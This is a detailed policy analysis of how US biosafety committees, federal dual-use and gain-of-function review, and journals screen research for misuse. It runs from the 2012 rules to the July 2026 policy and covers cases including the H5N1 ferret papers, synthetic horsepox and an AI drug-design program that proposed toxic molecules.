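*The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national survey, compared institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) with the committees that oversee research on people and animals. Most IBCs reviewed more than NIH requires, but they had fewer support staff than the other committees.

In a larger survey in March and April 2024, researchers asked about misuse directly. They contacted 1,096 people through the main professional association for biosafety and NIH's list of committee contacts, received 541 full or partial responses, and dropped 21 from outside the United States. Of the 295 people who said how they divided their time, 205 spent roughly three-quarters or more of it on biosafety, and only 17 spent that much on biosecurity. University respondents rated financial support for dual-use oversight at 2.1 on a scale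 from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), compared with 2.9 for legally required controls on dangerous pathogens. Respondents overall considered their dual-use training only somewhat good.

Of 180 university respondents, 93 said their workplace reviewed experiments for dual-use risk even when federal policy did not cover them. Across all types of institution, the share was 20% where one person handled biosafety and 56% where five or more did. More staff may make wider review possible, but institutions with riskier research probably also hire more staff.

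In the survey, respondents from at least 49 institutions said that their workplace did research that might produce enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, work for which the health department had set up a special review. Only three institutions had submitted such projects to the department. The respondents may have used a looser definition than the department did, or much of the work may not have been federally funded. The department may also have been missing most of the risky projects. The survey results don't show which of these explanations is correct.

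The survey has other serious limits. About half of those contacted did not respond, many respondents skipped questions, and one institution could have several respondents. The answers are the opinions of people who help to run the system. On average, they rated the dual-use policy's effectiveness in reducing risk at 2.8 out of 5, but nobody gave them sample projects to see which they would flag. The survey therefore shows how much time and money goes into looking for misuse, but it does not measure sensitivity.

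### Public minutes and the new NIH draft

Institutions must now post the minutes of every IBC meeting held since 1 June 2025 on their own websites, according to NIH (2026). They may remove trade secrets and details that would directly compromise security, but not the names of lead scientists. Outsiders previously had to request minutes. When Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for theirs in October 2021, none had supplied any six weeks later. Anyone could now repeat Hammond and Race's comparison on recent grants, or search the minutes for signs that members discussed misuse.

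A search of committee minutes for discussions of misuse might find little even where those discussions took place. NIH's draft template for minutes has headings for risk assessment, training, occupational health, biosafety level and incidents, but none for misuse. The examples under risk assessment include centrifuges and sharp instruments. Institutions may also choose whether to record discussions of matters outside NIH's policy. Publishing minutes also does not settle arguments over what research is worth doing. Boston University had posted its minutes voluntarily for years when one of its coronavirus experiments caused a national dispute in 2022.

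NIH's draft biosafety policy of 19 August 2026 would extend the rules to toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can transmit disease), and natural microbes that cause human disease. It would apply to laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project. Institutions would have to write their incident reports in lay language as far as possible and post them online with NIH's final response, according to the accompanying *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (NIH, 2026). This could help committees learn from accidents at other institutions. Hammond found it very hard to get information about such accidents.

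The proposal barely addresses misuse. The draft's statement of purpose mentions the "secure" conduct of research, and NIH invited comments on "any biosecurity challenges" in a question about enforcement. But the scope depends on whether a project involves a biohazard, and neither the scope nor the template for minutes instructs committees to consider what others could do with the findings. The riskiest pathogen work falls under the separate federal policy of July 2026. Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so April 2027 at the earliest.

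### Whether the committees are at fault

Defenders of the committees argue that they should not be blamed for missing harms they were never asked to look for. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper, holds that American biosafety has enough expertise and commitment but is not structured to produce the results people expect from it. ABSA International (2026), the biosafety professionals' association, wants NIH to state clearly what it expects of institutions and what it leaves to local oversight. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, published in August 2026, recommends that biosafety committees be "formally tasked" with considering misuse. Its proposals, which are much the same as the 2003 panel's, also include adding screening questions to application forms, training committee members, and letting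 committees refer difficult cases to a national panel.

The defence is convincing for a committee that has only the duties in the NIH Guidelines. It is weaker where a university has also made its biosafety committee the reviewer for dual-use research, because that committee was asked to consider misuse. It does not excuse the Ebola decision at Wisconsin, because containment is the committees' main job.

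Giving every IBC a formal duty to consider misuse would still leave a problem of incentives. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objects that the present system lets institutions judge their own research. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, replies that institutions have good reason to avoid weak committees, which lead to trouble. Johnson's point is strong for accidents, which happen on campus and bring the university bad press. But if a stranger misuses a published method years later, the university that approved the work may never hear of it.

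## Government dual-use review and how few projects it flags

Dual-use review is the one system that governments built to spot misuse in advance. In the US, a 2012 policy made federal agencies look for risky work among the projects they funded, and a 2014 policy gave duties to universities and other research institutions. In 2017 the government added a separate review for experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen. A 2024 policy combined dual-use and pandemic-pathogen review, and agencies had until May 2025 to implement it. That month the White House ordered a replacement, which appeared in July 2026. Almost all the evidence on how the system performs is therefore about the 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules.

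### What counts as dual-use research of concern

The 2014 definition, which GAO reproduces, required reviewers to decide whether, on "current understanding", they "reasonably anticipated" that a project would yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could "directly" misapply. The threat from misuse also had to be significant, with potentially broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment, military equipment or national security.

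Because the definition refers to "current understanding", reviewers judge a project by what scientists know when they propose it. If the work later produces a result that nobody expected, the reviewers still applied the definition correctly, though the public would think they had missed something.

"Reasonably anticipated" sets a probability threshold without giving a number. Suppose experts think an experiment has a 30% chance of making a virus resistant to the only good drug against it. A reviewer could reasonably take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and let the project pass, or take it to mean "a realistic possibility" and flag it.

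Because the definition covers knowledge and information, reviewers have to think about the write-up as well as the germ.

"Directly misapplied" is the hardest phrase to interpret. Misuse always depends on a stranger's decision, so it would count as remote under SACHRP's test for IRBs. If "directly" excluded harms that are remote in that sense, no research would qualify. The word makes more sense as a limit on how much further scientific work the stranger would need to do. A tested protocol for making a bacterium resist the standard antibiotics would qualify, whereas a general discovery about how cells recognise viruses probably would not. The definition sets no threshold for that further work, and the answer depends on whom the reviewer imagines doing it. A state weapons programme could complete work that would be too difficult for a lone graduate student. Cheaper equipment and better software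 also reduce the work needed, so a judgement from 2014 may be out of date.

Finally, the definition required only that someone could misapply the result. Reviewers did not have to know of anyone who wanted to. On its own, this condition might cover a good deal of ordinary microbiology, but the 2012 and 2014 policies kept the workload small by applying the definition only to certain experiments on certain agents.

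### One project's path through the review

In a hypothetical case under the 2014 rules, a virologist at an American university wants NIH money to find out which mutations let the Ebola virus escape a new antibody treatment, so that doctors can watch for them in an outbreak.

Under these policies, a virologist first checked the virus against a list of 15 agents and toxins, all of which the Federal Select Agent Program already controlled. The list included Ebola and highly pathogenic avian influenza. Projects on unlisted agents needed no dual-use review. Mousepox was not on the list, so the policies would not have required a review of the experiment that made it resist vaccines.

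Next, the virologist compares the expected results with seven effects:

- making an agent more harmful
- overcoming immunity or a vaccine
- making an agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an extinct agent.

Growing Ebola virus alongside the antibody until resistant forms appear would clearly count as making an agent resistant to treatment, but the university relies on the virologist to report the experiment.

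The university's institutional review entity (IRE), which may also be its biosafety committee, then decides whether the project would have one of these effects and whether it meets the definition of DURC. GAO found that such reviewers in the government's own laboratories use checklists and forms. At NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), they also discuss the project with the scientists.

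A project that counts as DURC can still go ahead. The institution writes a risk mitigation plan for both the experiment and the communication of its results, and the funding agency must approve it. The plan may change the design, tighten security or add tests of whether existing treatments still work. For the Ebola project, reviewers might suggest using a harmless virus that carries only Ebola's surface protein, if that is the part the antibody binds to. The IRE then checks regularly that the plan still fits the risks.

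The review happens early, when methods are still easy to change, and it can block funding. NIH officials told GAO that they would not fund a proposal that the institution's own reviewers had not approved. The review's weakness is that it depends on projects being referred. If the agent was not on the list, or the scientist did not expect the effect or chose not to mention it, nobody with the power to act had to review the project.

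### The unpublished count of DURC projects

NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents from December 2017 to June 2024. Many projects run for several years, so adding the annual figures together would count them more than once. The figures also cover only the first step, the check against the list. A project that tests a vaccine against an unaltered strain of anthrax would be counted, even though it raises no dual-use concern.

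Agencies do know how many projects went further. The 2012 policy required them to tell the president's homeland security adviser how many projects used a listed agent, how many were likely to produce one of the seven effects, and how many met the definition of DURC. The health department's agencies sent a report on their DURC reviews in December 2024, but GAO found that they do not share the results with the public. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the department's preparedness office said they had funded no DURC. NIH's figure matters much more, but outsiders know only that it was between zero and about 300 for those years.

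Security is a poor reason to withhold a count of projects. The Federal Select Agent Program already publishes how many restricted experiments, such as those that would make a dangerous pathogen resist drugs, it reviews, approves and denies each year. Officials at the CDC and the preparedness office told GAO they supported releasing such general information. FDA officials said they do not publish theirs because no rule requires it.

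If the government published the number of projects flagged as dual-use research of concern at each institution, outsiders could see whether universities with similar research flagged similar shares of it. Large differences would suggest that the universities were interpreting the definition differently. The counts would not show what share of the projects that should be flagged the review catches.

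### Four referrals for pandemic-pathogen review

The review that began in 2017 had a different scope. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, and NIH identified 21 affected projects or awards. The 2017 framework replaced the pause with a review by a group of health department officials. It covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning germs that someone has made more transmissible or virulent and that could probably spread out of control and cause serious illness or many deaths. It did not list specific agents, but it excluded naturally occurring germs, surveillance and vaccine production.

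The group applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, whether the laboratory could handle accidents and security breaches, and whether the scientists would communicate the results responsibly. Misuse was therefore one of several concerns. The two reviews used different definitions and covered different agents, so dividing the number of these referrals by the 200 to 300 NIH projects on listed agents would give a meaningless rate.

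NIH referred four projects to the group between 2018 and July 2025. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes the first three, all of which involved influenza. Two had held NIH awards since 2013 and had stopped during the pause. The group reviewed them in 2018 and let them continue. NIH funded the third after the scientists switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. A later fourth project received no funding. Because two of the four predated the framework, NIH referred only two new projects in about seven years.

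According to GAO's 2026 report, all three funded projects were changed to make them acceptable. In two of the four cases, the group recommended changes to reduce the risks or increase the benefits, but found no safer way to answer the scientists' question. None of the four was a clear false alarm. Four cases are too few to prove anything, but this is what one would expect if NIH referred only the most obvious cases, since a more cautious funder would also refer some projects that turned out to need no changes.

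GAO concluded in 2023 that the health department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. The department's review group could review only what a funding agency referred, and agencies had to refer work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. The framework set no standard for that phrase. One expert told GAO that it could mean such a pathogen was more likely than not to result, while others might take it to mean the result was certain. Officials at the department and the CDC agreed that the definition was open to subjective interpretation. NIH officials considered the criteria clear, but their infectious-disease institute, which had made all the referrals, had written extra guidance instructing its staff to err on the side of inclusion.

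If an institute errs on the side of inclusion but still refers only three projects in five years, it either receives few proposals that qualify or settles most cases before referral. The second is possible because a scientist whose proposal seems to need the department's review can, instead of asking for it, remove or change the relevant experiments or submit a new proposal. The referral count omits scientists who chose to change their work. Some may have dropped a dangerous experiment, which is what the review is meant to achieve, while others may have changed little except the wording. Without a count of these cases, readers cannot tell from the small number of referrals whether the review was lax or effective.

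GAO could not judge the reviewers' expertise either, because the department kept the group's membership confidential. Officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO recommended setting a standard for "reasonably anticipated" and being more open about the group, but the department had done neither by December 2025.

### The 2025 re-screening

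In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until new rules were ready. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice dated 18 June, repeated the order's definition, which covered research that could have significant consequences for society and that sought or achieved any of seven outcomes. These outcomes closely resembled the seven effects in the older policies, but the new definition dropped the list of agents. NIH gave the scientists and institutions it funded twelve days to search their own projects for such research and said it would accept no requests for exceptions.

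NIH also searched its own portfolio, and its staff and leaders disagreed about the result. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's account. The director's office asked the infectious-disease institute for every project that could meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The institute's staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not to meet the definition. NIH called this judgement inappropriate. Matthew Memoli, its principal deputy director, ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with final decisions to follow under the new policy.

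Critics described the same events as political interference with expert review. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, drew on reports in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post*. It said that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for work on tuberculosis, and that Memoli had flagged another 172 for possible suspension in a letter to the White House. It also said that Memoli had overruled the agency's experts to include nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they considered safe.

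Twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards were listed under the outcome concerning resistance to treatment. Treatment Action Group objected that most of the suspended studies sought the genes that already help the bacterium survive antibiotics or evade the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium. But a laboratory that exposes bacteria to a drug and keeps the survivors has literally produced resistance. Whether this could have significant consequences for society is a matter of judgement, especially when patients already carry resistant strains.

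The two accounts agree that staff specialists and a senior official, Memoli, assessed the same projects against the same definition and reached different answers. They were partly answering different questions, since the staff had asked which projects were dangerous gain-of-function research and Memoli wanted every project that might be. Neither side was neutral, since the staff worked for the institute that had funded the projects and NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, was already a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, as Reason (2025) noted.

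The suspensions do not prove that earlier reviewers had missed anything. The tuberculosis bacterium is not among the 15 listed agents, so the old DURC rules did not cover it, and no one has shown that any of the suspended projects was dangerous. If none was dangerous, NIH raised more than 40 false alarms. In a letter organised by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025), 40 organisations complained that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostics. But the episode does show how much the number of flagged projects depends on who does the counting, because a new definition and a new decision-maker raised the number of flagged awards above 200 without any change in the research.

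### The policy of July 2026

The White House had promised new restrictions within a few months, but they took more than fourteen months. The U.S. Government policy of 20 July 2026 replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and drops the list of 15 agents. It applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living organism, spoil food or water, or damage equipment. It would now cover vaccine-resistant mousepox.

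The government will no longer fund research that seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or runs a "substantial risk" of achieving one, if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. Research with only the potential to produce such an outcome may still receive federal money after review. The policy still covers misuse, because the consequences can include an "information hazard", meaning harm from the spread of knowledge. But the definition now begins with what happens to the organism, whereas the 2014 definition began with what the research would let others do. Reviewers who focus on the altered virus may spend less time on the paper about it.

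Referral has changed the most. Scientists must now submit the written statement with all federal life-science applications, whatever organism they involve, and an official at the institution must certify each application. The policy also makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, wording taken from the federal False Claims Act. Institutions with federal life-science funding must look for risky projects funded by other sponsors and report them every year. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to set up similar checks.

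If an agency is considering funding a potentially dangerous project, the scientist and the IRE must add a risk mitigation plan to their assessment of its risks and benefits. The plan might include better computer security, limits on access to materials, or a warning to journals before the scientists submit a paper. IRE members check each plan at least once a year. They may not review projects in which they have a conflict of interest.

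A single federal panel replaces the health department's anonymous group. Its members will include biologists and specialists in biosecurity, law enforcement, ethics and medicine. The panel must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations. This would meet part of GAO's 2023 criticism. The policy calls the panel an "independent third-party review body", which overstates its independence, since the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. It normally has 90 days to complete a review, or 30 in urgent cases.

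The panel's power to audit up to 25% of the statements of no concern is the policy's best tool for finding misses, but the policy sets no minimum. The panel must publish its recommendations, but the policy doesn't mention publishing audit results. Even an audit of the full 25% could miss every wrong statement if there were only a few, as at the invented university with its four misses. The audit would be more informative if outside specialists repeated some of the panel's judgements without knowing the first result. The 2025 dispute suggests that they would often disagree.

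The policy does not prohibit work done entirely on computers to build software or models that design new biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government lists as being of concern. If a scientist plans to make the designed organism in a laboratory, the ordinary rules apply. This distinction is easy to enforce, and a design by itself cannot infect anyone, but a published design or design tool can help someone in another laboratory do harm. The old definition's references to knowledge and information were meant to cover that kind of harm. For now, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet.

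### Objections from both sides

Supporters of the ban believe some experiments are too dangerous to justify even with good precautions. Bhattacharya, in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), called the ban groundbreaking and said such research could significantly endanger American lives. When the president signed the 2025 order, Bhattacharya argued that this research does not protect people from pandemics and could cause one by accident.

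ASM answers that the policy defines several categories of research so broadly that shutting them down would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should pay for better facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and says reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits. These provisions may not help basic research whose medical use is not yet known.

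Much of this dispute is about how much society loses when reviewers stop a harmless project. The loss is small if the research rarely leads to treatments, but may be large if it often does. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report, four said that gain-of-function research of concern had helped to produce vaccines or treatments, and four disagreed. Seven agreed that it had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of them considered the advances only incremental.

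SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some people who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. Their concern is reasonable, because the policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome but allows, after review, research that could "potentially" have one, and it gives no number or worked example to separate the two. The ambiguity GAO found in "reasonably anticipated" used to affect whether a project received an extra review, but it can now affect whether the project is legal to fund. The policy also defines a risk mitigation plan as "not a plan on how to allow" potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, yet requires one before the government may fund that research.

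Those who want stricter control can point to other gaps. The policy covers only institutions that receive or seek federal life-science funding, and it states that stopping dangerous work elsewhere would need a new law. Its panel can only make recommendations. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would instead create an independent board that could approve or refuse federal funding for high-risk projects.

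The penalties may also change what scientists report. A scientist who wrongly declares no concern risks losing federal funding, while one who flags a harmless project faces delay. Scientists should therefore flag more projects, which would mean fewer missed risks but many more false alarms. Those who fear a ban may instead avoid whole fields of research, and the panel's records would not show this.

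### How far the new policy has got

The policy set its deadlines by counting from 20 July 2026.

| Deadline | What must be in place |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | The single federal review panel |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies' guidance to research institutions, and the list of foreign countries, institutions and people of concern |
| 16 January 2027 | An IRE, a responsible official and annual training at each institution; new terms in federal awards |

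The first two deadlines have passed, but there is nothing yet to judge the new system by. Even if the panel started work on 18 October, it had existed for less than seven weeks by early December, about half the time it may take to review one project.

The projects that NIH paused in 2025 will stay paused until the agencies have issued their guidance and set up the panel, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The flagged projects can then go through the new process. They could provide an unusually good test of the reviewers' accuracy, because the institute's staff and NIH's leaders have already judged many of them. If the panel clears most of the tuberculosis studies, that will support the staff who tried to take them off the list. If it finds real dangers in them, then ordinary peer review and biosafety checks had missed those dangers for years.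 In either case, outsiders would learn more about the reviewers' accuracy than they can from the published counts, provided that the panel explains its decision on each project.

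## Published experiments that tested dual-use review

Agencies publish few of their dual-use decisions, so outsiders have learned most about reviewers' judgement from a handful of experiments that caused public disputes. This sample is skewed because it excludes any dangerous paper that nobody objected to. But in each case, outsiders can find out which reviewers saw the work, what they decided, and who first raised concerns.

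### The mousepox result of 2001

The Australian scientists who made mousepox deadlier were trying to develop a contraceptive for wild mice. Before starting, they sent their plan to the biosafety committee of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and then to a government committee on genetic engineering for final approval.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the scientists had told reviewers that the altered mousepox virus might suppress the immune system and kill the mice, but called this unlikely because the mice in earlier tests had been genetically resistant to mousepox. People still often cite the outcome as one that nobody could have foreseen. Ron Jackson, one of the two lead scientists, said that neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment.

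The reviewers therefore had a faint warning. To see the danger to people, they would also have had to realise that a similar change might help smallpox overcome its vaccine. Biosafety committees had no duty to consider this, and a dual-use reviewer who looked only for "reasonably anticipated" results might also have approved the plan.

After the experiment, Jackson and Ian Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The head of CSIRO consulted the Australian government, which did not object because the work had not broken the treaty banning biological weapons. That was a very lenient test for a scientific paper. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* gives a better reason for the government's decision: another team might make the same change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous it could be.

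In January 2001, a month before the paper came out in the *Journal of Virology*, Democracy Now! reported that the scientists had ended the project and publicly raised the alarm themselves. Jackson later pointed out that four earlier papers had described much the same effect in another animal poxvirus. If this knowledge was dangerous, editors had already approved its publication four times without a public dispute.

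### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them, but by early 2012 it had killed 59% of the people known to have caught it. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could spread this way among mammals.

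NIH had approved funding for both H5N1 projects, and US officials had inspected the laboratories and reviewed their security. But no US policy yet required anyone to consider how others might misuse the results. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a board of outside experts, had proposed such a review in 2007. The proposal had still not received an official response in late 2011, according to Rappert (2014), *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. It listed seven kinds of worrying experiment, and NTI's *Between Publishing and Perishing* notes that the H5N1 work matched at least two of them. A reviewer using that list would probably have flagged both projects before they started.

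*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier drew public attention to the work in September 2011, when he told a conference that an experiment had produced an airborne strain and that this was "very bad news". Sources disagree about who then sent the papers to the NSABB. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the editors of *Science* and *Nature* did, while the board's members wrote that the US government had asked them to review the papers. Their statement, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), praised the authors, peer reviewers, journals and government for recognising the danger before publication.

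The board at first unanimously advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and mutations that would let others repeat the work. Its members called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences". The advice was not binding. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments, and in February participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favoured full publication. The authors presented unpublished data there and then revised their papers.

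The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, heard a classified security briefing and reversed its position. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the reasoning of the majority and the minority. The majority thought the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not immediately help an attacker. Members had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations might help health officials monitor natural viruses. They feared that withholding the data would make other countries less willing to cooperate against pandemics. The minority thought Fouchier's altered virus appeared to be as harmful as the original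 strain, and that disease surveillance was too weak to make much use of the findings soon. The 18 voting members had the same papers and briefing but disagreed about both what the virus could do and how to weigh the risks.

Redaction had also proved very difficult. US policy since 1985 had treated basic research as either open or classified, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* adds that no authority was able and willing to decide who should receive the full versions. The Dutch government did use a legal power to forbid Fouchier to send the paper to the American journal without an export licence. It granted the licence, and *Nature* and *Science* published the two papers.

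### Whether review failed or worked on H5N1

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, thought the second decision was badly made. Richards reports in *Flu Review Criticized* that Osterholm complained to NIH within two weeks of the vote. In his letter, which Rappert quotes, Osterholm described "a bias toward finding a solution" that would get everyone out of a difficult situation, at the expense of rigorously comparing risks and benefits. Harris (2016), an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, saw a conflict of interest in the board because NIH funded and staffed it and also sponsored much of the research it judged.

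Those who think review worked can reply that somebody noticed the danger before publication and that independent experts examined it twice, changing their advice after seeing new data, as good reviewers should. The papers may also have been useful. Two sources in GAO's 2026 report considered them important because they identified the kinds of mutation that could let H5N1 spread among people. As of December 2025, 41 Americans had caught the virus since 2024 in cases linked to dairy herds, and scientists are now searching outbreak samples for such mutations. Another source in the report objected that earlier experiments on bird flu had not led directly to any approved vaccine or drug.

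The majority may have been right about the risk, so full publication does not show that review failed. The more serious failure was that reviewers did not consider misuse until the altered viruses existed and Fouchier had described them to a hall full of scientists. The board said institutions should identify such problems early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready. The government issued its first dual-use policy on the day the board began its March meeting.

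The reversal also shows how unstable expert judgement can be. Within about four months, the same board went from unanimously opposing full publication of Fouchier's methods to supporting it by two to one. The papers and the evidence had changed in between, but members had also learned that partial publication might be impossible. A single vote by such a board is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a paper is.

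### Horsepox and private money

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published an account of how scientists at the University of Alberta had built a horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, two of the scientists, Noyce and Evans (2018), wrote that it was the largest virus anyone had assembled and that synthetic biology could now probably produce any viral pathogen. Critics feared that somebody would use the same approach to recreate smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories.

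Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to turn horsepox into a vaccine, paid for the work. Even in the United States, such a project could have escaped dual-use review. Parker (2024) told a Senate committee in *Statement for the Record* that federal guidance was "strictly voluntary" for institutions without federal life-science funding. Horsepox was also not on the list of 15 agents, although the other list, of seven effects, included recreating an extinct agent.

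Canada requires every institution that works with pathogens to assess the dual-use risks of its research, regardless of who funds it, according to Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*. Private funding therefore cannot fully explain why the experiment went ahead. Even a rule that covers every institution stops an experiment only if reviewers judge the risk too high, and the Canadian scientists had a medical purpose that many reviewers would accept.

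David Evans, who led the team that built a poxvirus, told a WHO committee on smallpox research about the work in late 2016. Wider alarm began in July 2017, when *Science* reported the result. *PLOS ONE*'s dual-use committee then considered the team's paper and approved it. The most important fact, that a small team could build a poxvirus, was already public by then, so the journal's committee could have withheld only the details.

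### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022 a team at Boston University posted a preprint, a paper that scientists put online before peer review. It described a coronavirus that combined parts of an early COVID-19 strain with parts of the later Omicron variant. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work.

Newspapers soon reported that the hybrid had killed 80% of the infected mice, an unusually vulnerable type. An NIH official then said the agency had not known about the experiment and would ask the university to explain. NIH wanted to know whether the project should have gone to the health department's pandemic-pathogen review. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to inform NIH, although NIH grants had helped pay to develop some of the team's tools.

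Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the hybrid virus had become more dangerous. It was far deadlier to the mice than Omicron, which killed none, but less deadly than the early strain, which killed all of them. A reviewer would therefore see a gain of function only when comparing it with Omicron.

The existing lists did not settle whether the project needed the health department's review. The COVID-19 virus was not among the 15 agents in the dual-use policies. In 2021 the department had placed certain hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus under the strict controls of the Federal Select Agent Program, according to GAO, but the Boston hybrid contained parts of COVID-19 strains only. The case was either a failure of referral or a false alarm by the public, depending on whether the project needed that review.

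The preprint also made any later check by a journal almost pointless. *Preprinting Microbiology* had called in 2017 for preprint servers to adopt safeguards like those at journals, including attention to dual-use research. Musunuri and colleagues repeated the call in 2021, after the pandemic led far more scientists to post preprints. They also argued that scientists who post risky work must take more responsibility for checking it first.

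### A drug-design program that proposed poisons

The last of the five experiments used an AI program for designing medicines, not an organism. In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that the program could also propose toxic molecules. In under six hours, it produced about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The scientists did not make any of them.

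A Swiss government laboratory that studies protection against weapons prompted the test by inviting Urbina's company to speak at a conference about misuse of its technology. No review board had raised this danger with the company's scientists before the invitation, and they admitted that they had been naive about it in their earlier work.

No board would normally have reviewed the project for misuse, because it involved no human participants, no engineered genetic material and none of the 15 listed agents. Only the journal had an obvious opportunity to do so. Its publisher, Springer Nature, now has a policy called *Dual Use Research of Concern* that mentions chemical threats and allows editors to seek expert advice, refuse a paper, or remove one after publication.

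The program might not help a poisoner much. Its predictions may be wrong, and someone would still have to obtain the ingredients and make the chemical without being caught or killed. But many companies and universities had similar software, and the scientists needed less than a day to find a harmful use for theirs.

### What journals have screened and refused

In 2003 a group of 32 editors, most of them at American journals, agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits to society. Rappert gathered some of the few published counts of what followed, along with figures from the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder.

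| Work screened | Period | Number screened | Flagged | Refused over misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts at ASM journals (a sample) | After the 2003 agreement | 16,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Biology manuscripts at Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust grant applications | To the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust grant applications | 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 | 0 |

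The ASM journals flagged about one manuscript in 5,300, and the Nature group about one in 2,600. Neither rate shows how many dangerous papers the editors missed, because nobody knows what share of submissions were dangerous. If one biology manuscript in 1,000 were dangerous, the Nature group would have received about 74 of them, and its editors would have caught at most 38%, even if all 28 of their flags were correct. If only one in 10,000 were dangerous, the group would have received about seven, and its editors could have caught them all.

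The ASM journals now have one of the more thorough systems. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words, including the names of the most dangerous pathogens, and people answer questions about its potential for misuse. The editor-in-chief reviews any flagged paper and may send it to a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. According to *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023), as of February 2023 these journals had never rejected or redacted a paper because of dual-use concerns, although they had published some with an accompanying editorial.

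Refusals elsewhere are almost as rare. Nightingale's *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* describes an editor who told a 2008 meeting that her journal had rejected two manuscripts, one on a way to defeat smallpox tests and one that modelled anthrax attacks. The smallpox paper's author refused to change it and later published it in another journal. In 2016, Harris knew of no other rejections. One editor's refusal achieves little if the next editor has no policy or does not know about the first decision.

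Authors sometimes agree to withhold details from a paper. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on an apparently new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence, because no available antitoxin seemed to work against it. The scientists had first consulted several US government agencies. Government scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin, which removed the main reason for secrecy. The authors had lost little by waiting, so a temporary redaction does fairly little harm if the feared danger turns out not to exist.

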